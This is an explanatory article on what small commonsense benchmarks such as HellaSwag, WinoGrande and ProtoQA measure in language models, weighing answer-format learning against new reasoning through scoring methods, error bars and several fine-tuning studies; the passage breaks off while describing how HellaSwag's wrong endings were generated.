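# Answer format or new reasoning: what small commonsense benchmarks measure in language models

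## How a commonsense benchmark produces a score, and the claim that the score reflects format

A commonsense benchmark is a fixed set of questions about everyday life with known answers. The questions cover things most adults know without study, such as what a person will probably do next or which tool suits a household job. A language model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Developers publish the score with a new model as evidence of how well it reasons about ordinary situations.

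A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. Fine-tuning, one kind of post-training, continues the training on examples of a particular task. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, written as instructions with example answers. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard.

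Scores on commonsense benchmarks usually rise after fine-tuning or instruction tuning, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the model has become better at everyday reasoning. Others think it already had the knowledge from pretraining and has mostly learned the answer format, meaning which answers the task allows and the form they must take, such as a letter or a label.

### Five common benchmarks

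Five benchmarks come up again and again in this dispute.

| Benchmark | Subject of the questions | Options | Score from guessing | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | which of two things an ambiguous sentence refers to | 2 | 50% | 1,267 |
| HellaSwag | how an everyday scene continues | 4 | 25% | 10,042 |
| Social IQA | people's intentions, reactions and motives | 3 | 33% | 1,954 |
| PIQA | physical objects and how to use them | 2 | 50% | 1,838 |
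| CommonsenseQA | general everyday concepts | 5 | 20% | 1,221 |

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for scoring base models, lists these sizes. Only HellaSwag is large, and the standard uses a random sample of just 1,000 of its questions. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) points out that the first four benchmarks in the table cover different subjects but all require information that the question leaves unstated.

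*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (Fang, Tzou and colleagues, 2026) includes a HellaSwag question in which a boy is running down a track and the model has to choose what he does next. The options are that he runs into a car, gets in a mat, lifts his body above the height of a pole, or stands on his hands and springs. The pole ending is correct because the run is the approach to a jump, although nothing in the question mentions athletics.

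### Two ways to read off an answer

Researchers can get a model's answer to that question in two ways. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the opening of the scene. The researcher computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each ending and counts the most probable ending as its answer. In multiple-choice scoring, the prompt lists all four endings under labels, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the labels.

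The two methods can disagree about the same model. The probabilities below are invented.

| Ending | Probability of the text | Log-probability per character | Probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. runs into a car | 0.0004 | −0.52 | 0.31 |
| 2. gets in a mat | 0.00002 | −0.83 | 0.24 |
| 3. lifts his body above the height of a pole | 0.0000001 | −0.39 | 0.23 |
| 4. stands on his hands and springs | 0.000001 | −0.45 | 0.22 |

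Raw text probability favours short endings because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below one. Cloze scoring therefore needs a correction for length, and a common one divides the natural logarithm of the probability by the number of characters. For the car that gives −7.8 / 15 = −0.52, and for the pole −16.1 / 41 = −0.39. The value nearest zero wins, so cloze scoring picks the pole, which is correct. Multiple-choice scoring picks the car, because the label probabilities are almost equal and the first label's is slightly higher. We would expect this result from a model that can predict fairly well what runners do on tracks but has barely learned to use a numbered list of options.

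Evaluators choose the correction, and without it the cloze answer above would also be the car. Gu and colleagues correct for length in characters on HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA. For CommonsenseQA they divide the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:", so that an unusual phrase such as "whirlpool bath" is not penalized for being rare. WinoGrande needs no correction because each option goes into the blank in turn and the model scores only the rest of the sentence, which is the same for both.

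With real models, the gap between the methods is large. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 grade-school science questions, Meta's Llama 3 8B has published scores of 60.2% by cloze and 78.6% by multiple choice, both with 25 solved examples in the prompt. The larger Llama 3 70B scores 69.0% and 93.7%. But the weakest eight of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested scored clearly above chance on ARC-Challenge by cloze and near chance by multiple choice.

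They also tracked the scores of one model, OLMo-7B-0424 from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, throughout pretraining. Early on, cloze scores rose while multiple-choice scores stayed at chance. After about 400 billion tokens, the multiple-choice scores began to rise, and they ended well above the cloze scores. So handling labelled options is a skill that develops separately from the one cloze scoring measures, and a model can acquire it during pretraining. The OLMES rule is to score every base model both ways and keep the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a later model in the same family, follows that rule. This removes some of the format effect from base-model scores, and a comparison that skips it will overstate what post-training added.

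### The claim in a strong and a weaker form

The argument that benchmark scores reflect format has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a pretrained model already has everything that most commonsense benchmarks require except the answer format. In the weak version, more than half of the points a model gains from fine-tuning come from learning how to answer. The weak version is related to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining.

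Results from base models are enough to refute the strong form, taken literally. Gu and colleagues report HellaSwag cloze scores of 48.0% for Pythia-1B, a small early model, and 89.5% for Llama 3 70B. Cloze scoring uses no labels or set phrases, so answer labelling cannot account for the 41-point gap, which reflects differences in the models' size and pretraining. A defender can fairly reply that the strong form was only ever about what post-training adds, but then it differs from the weaker form only in saying "all" instead of "most".

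The weaker form is a claim about a proportion, which could vary by benchmark, model or training set. Practitioners are also divided on it. Fang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning for reasoning mainly exploits capabilities already encoded in the base model, which is close to the format argument. In the same passage, they describe fine-tuning as the way to add new knowledge or change the style of a response. They fine-tune on commonsense questions, among other tasks, and a reader cannot tell from an accuracy figure whether the fine-tuning added knowledge or changed the style.

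### Five sources of a higher score

Suppose a model got the running-track question wrong before training and right afterwards. Any of five things could have happened.

- It now gives its answer in a valid format. Before training it wrote a paragraph about athletics, which the scoring program could not match to any of the four endings. Now it writes "ending3".
- It now uses knowledge it had already stored. Before training it named an ending, more or less at random, although its pretraining text had linked running on a track to jumping over a bar. This is elicitation: getting a model to show an ability it already has.
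- It has memorised the answer. The question, or a close copy, was in the training data. Researchers call this contamination.
- It has learned to exploit a flaw in the question. "Gets in a mat" is hardly English, and a model can learn to avoid odd wording without using the scene at all, a weakness for which HellaSwag is well known.
- It has learned to reason about the scene in a way that it could not before, however anyone prompted it or however many answers they sampled. This alone is a new capability.

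A correct answer looks the same in all five cases. Gevers and Daelemans name flawed items, contamination and unstable scoring choices among the things that distort commonsense scores, and a rise in the score can reflect all of them at once. The format argument concerns the first two of the five cases, which go together because a valid format raises the score far above chance only if the model has stored knowledge to express. Memorised answers and flawed questions are a problem for both sides of the dispute because they produce gains that come from neither format nor reasoning. Showing that a gain involved no new reasoning therefore does not show that it came from format.

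### Splitting accuracy into two factors

For a model that writes its answer out, part of the format effect is easy to measure. A scoring program counts an unreadable answer as wrong, so every correct answer is also a valid one, and it follows that

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of answers in valid format} \times \text{accuracy among valid answers}.$$

In an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model gives 400 answers in a valid format before fine-tuning, and 300 of them are correct. Its accuracy is 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%. After fine-tuning, it gives 800 valid answers, of which 600 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. The share of valid answers that are correct is still 75%, but the doubled score could be misread as a doubling of the model's common sense.

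Some published scores are hard to explain unless the first factor was very low. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, with several methods. One method trains a model on outputs it generated with demonstrations in its context. After this training, the model scored 2.1% on HellaSwag and 1.4% on Social IQA. Guessing in the right form would earn about 25% and 33%, more than ten times as much, so the most likely explanation is that hardly any of the model's answers were in the right form.

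The identity has limits. Cloze and multiple-choice scoring by probability always take the most probable option as the answer, so the share of valid answers is 100% by construction, and any trouble with format affects only the second factor, accuracy among valid answers. That accuracy also depends on which questions get valid answers. If a model at first gives valid answers mainly to easy questions, its accuracy starts out inflated, and the model may have improved on harder questions even if the figure stays at 75%.

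A valid answer can also fail because of its format. On the running-track question, the Qwen2.5-3B model that Fang and colleagues started from replied that the correct ending was "Ending1: lifts his body above the height of a pole". It had picked the right ending but given it the wrong label. Under the identity, that reply counts as a wrong answer in valid format, so a labelling error looks like ignorance. A rise in the first factor, the share of valid answers, is therefore good evidence of format learning, but a rise in the second, accuracy among valid answers, is only weak evidence of anything else.

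### What the training data teaches a model to write

Much of the research on fine-tuning for common sense uses one training set, Commonsense170K. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *LLM-Adapters*, a comparison of parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. It combines the training questions of eight benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), PIQA, Social IQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, the easy and challenge halves of ARC, and OpenBookQA (elementary science). It does not include CommonsenseQA. WinoGrande supplies the largest share, 63,200 of roughly 170,000 examples.

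Every example gives an instruction, then the question and its labelled options, then a line listing the permitted answers, such as "answer1/answer2/answer3/answer4". The model has to learn to produce a single phrase, "the correct answer is answer1", with the label changed as needed. *commonsense filtered*, a dataset in this format on the sharing site Hugging Face, contains just 15 different outputs, none of which includes any reasoning. Hu and colleagues had ChatGPT write out the solution steps for their companion set of maths problems, but for common sense they trained only on the final answers.

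A model needs far fewer than 170,000 examples to learn a five-word phrase, so the training set must offer more than the format. Each example also shows which option is correct, and over tens of thousands of questions from the same source, a model can learn a good deal about what correct options in that source look like. Training on data that resembles a benchmark but doesn't contain its test questions is called training on the test task. LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, averaged 81.5% over the eight tests with the best fine-tuning method, compared with 77.0% for ChatGPT, which had no such training. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher score to the overlap between the training sets and the tests, and they limit the claim to specific tasks.

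The phrase can dominate a model's answers well outside common sense. Fang and colleagues took a Qwen2.5-3B model trained by reinforcement learning on competition maths, where it scored 63.8%, and fine-tuned it separately on each of the eight commonsense tasks. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Maths accuracy fell to an average of 8.3%, and to zero after the PIQA training. The commonsense data had taught the model to answer at once. For example, when asked how many vertical asymptotes a certain curve has, the fine-tuned model wrote "the correct answer is" and a boxed 6, with no working. Before fine-tuning, the same model had factored the denominator and found the correct answer, 2.

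The same experiments give a rough idea of how much of a gain on these tests might come from format. Fang and colleagues trained their models on all eight tasks together, using a modified LoRA that protects maths ability. The 1.5B model rose from 33.3% to 79.5%, and the 3B model from 54.6% to 84.6%. The smaller model's starting score is suspiciously low, since blind guessing would earn about 35% if each test counts equally, or 33% if every question does. Gu and colleagues scored four base models of similar size on the same eight benchmarks, using five solved examples in the prompt and the better of two scoring methods, and those models averaged between 51% and 68%. If the 1.5B model had about as much stored knowledge as those four, then between 18 and 34 of the 46 points it gained reflect knowledge it had before the commonsense training. That is between two fifths and three quarters of the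 gain. Because this range includes one half, the weaker form of the claim could be true or false of this model. The comparison is also loose, because the other four models had different pretraining and a different prompt.

### How much of a difference is chance

Many studies use these tests to detect much smaller effects. In *LoRA-DA*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B on Commonsense170K with five variants of LoRA. Their variant averaged 84.3%, the best earlier one 84.0% and plain LoRA 83.9%. They present this 0.3-point lead as an improvement on the state of the art.

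Whether 0.3 points means anything depends first on sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have written. A model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that on either side. At 75% accuracy the margin is about 2.7 points for 1,000 questions and 0.8 points for 10,000. CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande sit near the first figure, and the full HellaSwag near the second. For the 500 questions of OpenBookQA it is 3.8 points.

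Comparing two models on the same questions narrows the margin, because they tend to find the same questions hard and the luck of the draw partly cancels out. If the scores of models A and B have a correlation of ρ across questions, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

When two models score near 75% on separate samples of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is 3.8 points. If they answer the same 1,000 questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 2.7 points. Averaging over repeated answers to each question reduces it further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates these effects for a coding benchmark of 164 problems, where a model scoring 50% has a standard error of 4 points. Testing both models on the same problems and averaging repeated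 answers reduces the error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

Given the sizes of the eight tests and the scores that Zhang and colleagues report, each model's average has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points. A 0.3-point lead would exceed the margin of error for a paired comparison only if the two models got almost exactly the same questions right and wrong, with a correlation near 0.9. Two fine-tuned copies of one base model might be that similar, but we can't tell from the averages alone.

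The formula also leaves out random variation between training runs. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on six commonsense sets separately, five times each, and report standard errors across runs of 0.1 to 0.8 points. A standard error of 0.8 over five runs implies a standard deviation of nearly 2 points between single runs. The method's average gain of 1.3 points over ordinary training is more credible than a lead of 0.3, but it varies by test. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on ARC-Challenge and fell by 0.7 on BoolQ.

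Sampling error is a smaller concern than prompt format in working out what a score measures. Gu and colleagues cut five of their ten tests to 1,000 questions, reasoning that prompt format usually changes a score more than extra questions would reduce its sampling error. For Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, the sampling margin is under 3 points, while the published cloze and multiple-choice scores differ by 18 points.

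## Two direct tests of what models learn from commonsense training data

Researchers can separate format learning from the other sources of a higher score by changing the training data. If training teaches only format, the choice of training questions should hardly matter, provided the answers have the right form. Two groups tried this in 2021. Their models had fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the results are dated, but few later experiments address the question so directly.

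### The argument that common sense is too large to teach

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, explain why one might expect training on a commonsense task to teach a model little beyond the task's format. People know a vast number of everyday facts, such as that steel is hard and planets are big, and no training set of a practical size can cover them all. A model that can answer everyday questions in general must therefore have learned most of these facts elsewhere, most likely during pretraining.

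They use two sentences about steel to illustrate the danger of expecting more. In a test sentence, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of steel", and the model has to decide what "it" refers to. A training example compares a steel property with a wooden one and asks which was harder. A model could learn from the training example that steel is hard and then answer the test question correctly, which would raise its score, but still know nothing about styrofoam or other materials.

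The premise is hard to dispute, but it is about common sense in general and doesn't settle what raises a particular score. A benchmark samples only a small part of common sense, and a training set from the same source may cover much of that part. The argument is also about the number of facts, whereas a skill such as comparing the sizes of two objects applies to countless objects and might need only a modest number of examples. Elazar and colleagues allow for this possibility when they discuss their results. They are also describing what a training set *should* do, which differs from what they found it doing.

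### Holding back the answers

Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) started from the same expectation in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*. They adapted two pretrained models, GPT-2 (774 million parameters) and BART (400 million), in three ways each.

- Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model.
- Prefix-tuning leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of trainable numbers to each layer, about 0.9 million for GPT-2 and 1.4 million for BART. These work like a learned preamble to every question.
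- Autoprompt changes no weights at all. It adds ten tokens to the question and searches for the ten that make the correct answers most probable. To a person, the resulting tokens are usually meaningless.

Ten tokens can hold hardly any facts, so Autoprompt comes close to pure elicitation.

Neither dataset offers answer options. ProtoQA contains survey questions in the style of the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Name a vegetable that is about as big as your head". The model produces a ranked list, and each answer earns credit according to how many of 100 people gave an equivalent one. In CommonGen, the model receives three to five words and must write a sentence that uses them all to describe a scene.

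With all the ProtoQA training data, full fine-tuning scored about 63% of the available credit for ten answers, and prefix-tuning scored 61% to 63%. People score 73%. Autoprompt raised one model from 31% untrained to 42%, and the other from 38% to 45%, which is 36% of the fine-tuning gain for the first model and 28% for the second. Autoprompt is a crude search, and a better elicitation method might have produced more of the gain. If none could, most of the gain on ProtoQA would have come from something other than elicitation, and the weaker form of the format claim would be false there.

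Ma and colleagues then trained on two subsets of the 44,964 ProtoQA examples. One contained 18,855 examples whose answers shared no words with the correct answers in the test. The other, with 17,461 examples, contained the 100 training questions most similar to each test question. A model that learns only the structure of the task should do equally well when trained on either subset.

When trained on the subset with no overlap in answers, full fine-tuning did much worse than it had with all the data. Prefix-tuning declined less, and Autoprompt did about as well as before, making it the best of the three methods on this subset. When trained on the subset of similar questions, full fine-tuning did as well as it had with the whole dataset. The two subsets are nearly the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Most of what full fine-tuning gained from ProtoQA must have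 come from training questions that resembled the test.

The subset without overlap may exaggerate the effect because, by construction, none of its answers are correct on the test. Fine-tuning makes the answers it trains on more probable and others less probable, so it could have pushed correct answers down the model's list. Some of the drop may therefore reflect this damage rather than missing content. Autoprompt is much less able to cause such damage.

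The comparison on CommonGen is better controlled, because Ma and colleagues used a low-overlap subset and a random subset of the same size, 17,914 examples. They scored the models' sentences with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written ones. Full fine-tuning scored 34.1 with the random subset and 31.5 with the low-overlap one, while prefix-tuning scored 33.4 and 32.8. The content of the training data mattered less here, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the prompt already containing most of the words the answer needs.

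Autoprompt scored 0.3 on CommonGen and never produced a meaningful sentence, even with all the training data. But BART had seen many English sentences in pretraining, and prefix-tuning elicited good ones without changing its weights. Failing to elicit an ability is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks it.

### Changing the question slightly

What the models learned from full fine-tuning could still have been a better way of reasoning. To test this, Ma and colleagues chose 30 questions that the models had answered at least partly correctly and changed each one slightly, so that the same reasoning would lead to different answers. For example, they changed "as big as your head" to "as big as your fist". Four researchers then rated BART's answers to both versions.

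| Method | Correct, original questions | Correct, changed questions | Answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 54.8% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| Prefix-tuning | 53.6% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| Autoprompt | 43.7% | 30.9% | 38.1% |

Asked for a vegetable as big as a fist, the fully fine-tuned BART gave ten answers, nine of which it also gave for a vegetable as big as a head. Asked for a sport that needs little equipment, it repeated eight of the ten answers it had given for a sport that needs a lot, including hockey and golf. The "content" therefore appears to be a stock of answers for each topic, which the model reuses largely regardless of the rest of the question. For example, "cauliflower" was an answer to a training question about vegetables that people like to steam, and the model gave it again for a vegetable as large as a head, where it happens to be correct. This reuse loosely resembles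 memorising answers, and it can raise a score without any new reasoning.

The size of the fall is hard to interpret for two reasons. Ma and colleagues picked questions the models had already got partly right, so luck alone would make scores on the changed versions lower. They also point out that the new questions are harder because such questions rarely appear in any text.

The Autoprompt row does not fit the idea that the repetition came from memorising training answers. Autoprompt left the model's pretrained weights unchanged, yet accuracy fell by 12.8 points, slightly more than the 12.5 for full fine-tuning, and the model repeated almost as many answers. A simpler explanation is that BART already tended to answer by topic, and that fine-tuning gave it better answers for each topic without removing that tendency. The tendency did not hold in every case. When the question changed from what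 a monk would *not* own to what a monk would own, the fully fine-tuned model replaced its whole list with one that included a Bible, a robe and a rosary.

### Scoring sentences in pairs

A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which a small change of wording changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Experts wrote the 273 sentences of the original Winograd Schema Challenge. Crowdworkers wrote WinoGrande, a collection in the same style with about 41,000 training examples.

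Evaluators normally score each sentence separately. A model that ignores the changed word will choose the same noun in both sentences and get exactly one right, for a score of 50%. Elazar and colleagues give a point only if the model gets both sentences right, which means that a pair scores

$$\min(\text{score on sentence 1},\ \text{score on sentence 2}).$$

A model that ignores the changed word now scores zero, and one that guesses independently on each sentence scores 25%. After fine-tuning on WinoGrande, RoBERTa-large (about 335 million parameters) got 71.5% of WinoGrande sentences right but only 58.5% of pairs. On the original challenge, it got 89.7% of sentences and 79.4% of pairs right.

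They also looked for artifacts, which are accidental clues that give the answer away. In one check they deleted both nouns, and in another they kept only the part of the sentence with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". Nobody can properly answer a question with this much missing, so a score above chance suggests clues in the wording or memorised items. An answer-only test, which removes the question from a multiple-choice item, works the same way. With the nouns deleted, the fine-tuned RoBERTa still got 40.4% of the original pairs and 31.1% of the WinoGrande pairs right. It also solved the trophy sentence this way, possibly because the famous sentence appears on many websites.

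Elazar and colleagues then tested six models zero-shot, meaning with no training on the task. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, blanked out the word that determines which noun is correct, and compared the probabilities of the two candidates for the blank. After "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too", the model should give "large" a higher probability than "small". To check that the new form was no harder than the old one, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each. It scored 65.0% by pair on the new form and 55.9% on the old.

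In the zero-shot test on WinoGrande, ALBERT-xxlarge did best, with 20.8% of pairs correct, and RoBERTa-large got 12.5%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models were performing at random and that pretraining had given them almost no common sense.

That conclusion rests on WinoGrande. On the original challenge, ALBERT-xxlarge got 57.6% of pairs right, and it still got 54.8% without the sentences that earlier researchers had judged solvable by word association. Elazar and colleagues discount these results because of the artifacts, but a fine-tuned RoBERTa got only 34.4% on the same reduced set with the nouns deleted, so artifacts probably don't explain all of ALBERT's score. WinoGrande may also understate RoBERTa's ability, because a version of RoBERTa was used to filter out easy items, and this filtering caused part of RoBERTa's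 low score.

"Random" also describes the errors poorly. Sentence accuracy equals the share of pairs with both answers right plus half the share with exactly one right. RoBERTa-large got 54.9% of sentences and 12.5% of pairs right, so in 2 × (54.9 − 12.5), or about 85%, of pairs it got exactly one answer right, which means it chose the same word for both sentences. Independent guessing would do so half the time. As with BART's answers about vegetables, the answer usually stayed the same when the question changed.

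### How fast the scores rise with more training

Elazar and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on increasing amounts of WinoGrande data and tested them on held-out sentences. Each figure below is an average over three runs.

| Training examples | BERT, sentences | BERT, pairs | RoBERTa, sentences | RoBERTa, pairs | ALBERT, sentences | ALBERT, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0% | 8.7% | 56.4% | 16.6% | 55.6% | 17.2% |
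| 500 | 49.3% | 12.4% | 49.7% | 14.2% | 60.1% | 32.4% |
| 2,000 | 51.4% | 22.3% | 49.7% | 16.4% | 62.9% | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | 48.3% | 29.3% | 50.4% | 39.3% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 39.3% | 60.4% | 53.1% | 76.8% | 64.2% |

Elazar and colleagues read the curves as evidence that the models had no commonsense reasoning after pretraining and that training data added it very slowly. On this reading, the models learned whatever they could do by the end during fine-tuning, which is nearly the opposite of the format argument. ALBERT fits this reading less well, because its pair score tripled within 2,000 examples. Elazar and colleagues suggest that ALBERT may already have stored some of the facts and quickly learned how to reason with them.

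The sentence columns point to a less flattering explanation. BERT's pair score rose by 31 points, but its accuracy on sentences rose by only 2. If both columns cover the same pairs, the share of pairs with both answers wrong must have risen from about 3% to 30%, almost as much as the share with both right. BERT had learned that a different telling word means a different answer, but had barely learned which answer goes with which word. Pair scoring rewards a model for learning that the answer always switches, which is a fact about how the test works. A model that always switches its answer, but chooses the direction at random, gets half of all pairs right, which is double the supposed chance level.

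ALBERT's early jump looks similar. It gained 36 points on pairs and 7 on sentences during the first 2,000 examples, then 11 on pairs and 14 on sentences over the next 14,000. It seems to have learned the structure of the task quickly and the content slowly, so the format argument fits the first stage well but not the second.

The experiment's design may also have slowed some of the learning. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the same models on the same Winograd sentences in six set-ups. Some had the model judge whether a single noun was correct, and others had it choose between nouns. Some added a new output layer, and one kept the layer from pretraining. Switching from the set-up used for earlier BERT results to the one used for its successor, RoBERTa, raised validation accuracy by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and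 10.5 for BERT, although the switch gave neither model new information.

In the table above, each model had to train a new output layer from scratch. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pretrained output layer, RoBERTa got 35.6% of pairs right after 1,000 examples, compared with 16.3% with the new layer. RoBERTa's slow start was therefore partly due to having to learn how to give an answer. The change did not help ALBERT, which scored 34.9% instead of 42.9% at the same point, and progress was still gradual overall. Training was also unstable. In the main experiment, RoBERTa's sentence accuracy fell from 59.7% at 6,000 examples to 50.4% at 8,000, then recovered to 62.9% at 10,000. It is hard to interpret these changes as a loss and return of common sense.

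### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups found that full fine-tuning teaches models more than format, but they disagree about how much knowledge the models had beforehand. Ma and colleagues found knowledge that ten extra tokens could bring out, while Elazar and colleagues found almost none.

Model size is an unlikely explanation, because all the models in the main comparisons had between about 220 and 770 million parameters. The tasks differ much more. ProtoQA asks for the things people most often associate with a topic, and a model can learn such associations by predicting text. People who write Winograd schemas try to choose words for which associations don't help. For example, trophies and suitcases can both be large or small. Scoring widens the gap, since ProtoQA gives partial credit for a list, while pair scoring gives no credit if only one of the two sentences is correct.

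The 30 changed questions are the part of Ma and colleagues' study most like a Winograd pair, and their results agree fairly well with the Winograd results. Models of this size had stored many everyday associations but often failed to adjust their answer when a detail of the question changed. Whether that counts as common sense depends on the test. Fine-tuning improved the associations for ProtoQA. It also made the Winograd models more sensitive to the changed word, but their answers were often still wrong.

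### A few examples as an interface to stored knowledge

The best evidence for the format argument from this period involved larger models. Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, trained models to complete statements from ATOMIC 2020, a database of 1.33 million everyday facts. Each fact links two phrases by one of 23 relations, such as where an object usually is or what a person will want after an event. Given "nail" and the location relation, a model might answer "in wall". The test used only objects and events absent from the training data, so a model could not repeat a stored fact about them.

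T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, was trained on three examples per relation, 69 in all. Human raters accepted 75.7% of its completions as at least sometimes true, compared with 86.4% after training on the full database. GPT-3 improved from 39.9% to 71.7% when its prompt included three examples, with no additional training. Da and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on a few examples teaches a model an "interface" to knowledge from pretraining. This seems right, because 69 examples could hardly teach a model about thousands of unrelated objects and events.

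An experiment that varied the wording of each relation supports their interpretation. They expressed the relation as an ordinary phrase, such as "You are likely to find a nail in a", a new symbol with no prior meaning, or a phrase that belonged to a different relation. With 30 examples per relation, 31.9% of the generated words matched reference answers with the right phrase, 18.1% with the symbol and 15.6% with the wrong phrase. The wrong phrase did slightly more harm than the symbol, so the model must have been using what it already knew about the words.

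Da and colleagues also compared the weights before and after training. The largest changes were in the parts of the network that control which words it attends to, while the feed-forward layers, where other researchers had located stored facts, changed little. This evidence is weaker because, as they note, a group of weights that changes little on average can still contain a few critical ones.

Teaching the interface with a few examples worked well only for the large models. The smaller GPT-2 XL went from 36.6% accepted answers without training to 40.1% with three examples per relation and 72.5% with the full database, so the few examples produced only about a tenth of the full gain. Small models thus appear to need the content of the training data, while large ones mostly need to see what the task is. That would help explain why Ma and colleagues and Elazar and colleagues, whose models were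 smaller than GPT-2 XL, found that fine-tuning did much more than teach format.

Still, an accepted answer is a lenient measure, because raters could accept a completion that was only "sometimes" true. Da and colleagues showed that a few examples can bring out stored associations, which is also roughly what Autoprompt did on ProtoQA. They did not test whether a model can adjust its answer when a detail changes, as Winograd pairs require.

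### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the main 2021 experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. The Winograd challenge has become much less interesting as a test, and *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) notes that some of its creators have declared it solved. However, models score lower on *WinoWhat* (2025), a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, than on the original.

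Research on other kinds of question mostly favours the interface idea. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that a model learned training examples much more slowly when they contained facts it did not already know. When it performed best, it had learned most of the familiar examples and few of the new ones. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), five models did best on factual questions after only 240 training examples, and more data often made them worse. WinoGrande scores, by contrast, keep rising over a long range of training set sizes, but recalling a fact is a different task from noticing that one word has changed the answer.

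*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on ARC's multiple-choice science questions and found that accuracy improved gradually with training on correct answers. Accuracy jumped suddenly when the method also used a copy of the model trained on wrong answers, and chose the option that the first copy favoured most strongly relative to the second. Gradual curves, including those for WinoGrande, may therefore reflect training that slowly draws out knowledge the model already has, as well as slow learning of new knowledge.

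The recent study most similar to the Winograd experiment tests everyday advice. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios, each in two versions with a small difference that changes the best action. For example, one version says "couch" and the other says "lamp", and only the couch is too heavy to carry. The researchers tested ten models in July 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

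When the hidden obstacle was present, the models chose the right action 80% to 100% of the time. When the edit removed it, they still chose the action meant for the obstacle in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 was essentially perfect on the first version and wrong 18% of the time on the second. Averaged over both versions, accuracy ranged from 71% for Llama 4 Scout to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 93% for the raters. Switching answers in the wrong direction earns no credit in this average, so it avoids the flaw in pair scoring. Most of these models still have the weakness that BART and RoBERTa showed in 2021, though it is much smaller.

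Li and colleagues did not vary anyone's training data, so we cannot tell from their results whether post-training produced the improvement. They tried to elicit better answers from four of the models by asking them to think step by step, list the necessary conditions or break the goal into parts. Of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, one gave a statistically reliable gain, of 4 points on a scale where 100 means always changing the answer correctly. If the missing ability is latent in these models, simple instructions are not enough to bring it out.

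## HellaSwag with the question removed

An answer-only test removes the whole question, rather than changing one detail, to check whether a model can choose the right answer without it. If the benchmark works as intended, the model should do no better than guessing. On HellaSwag, large models do much better than that, largely because of how its makers produced the wrong answers.

### Real endings and machine-written ones

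HellaSwag replaced an earlier benchmark, *SWAG* (2018), in which a model reads the caption of a video clip and picks the caption that came next. The correct ending is the real next caption, and a small language model wrote the three wrong ones. BERT soon came close to human scores, and two groups tested it without the first caption. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) reported that BERT got 80.9% of the questions right with the first caption and 70.0% without it. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported 86.7% and 74.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so in both studies BERT kept about four fifths of its lead over guessing when it saw only the endings.

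Zellers and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had mostly taught BERT to tell human writing from machine writing. They built HellaSwag to remove the clues BERT had used to do this. Its scenes come from ActivityNet, a collection of captioned videos, and from the how-to site WikiHow. The correct ending is again the real continuation. For the wrong endings, they fine-tuned GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, on each source, used it to generate many candidates, and selected among them by adversarial filtering.

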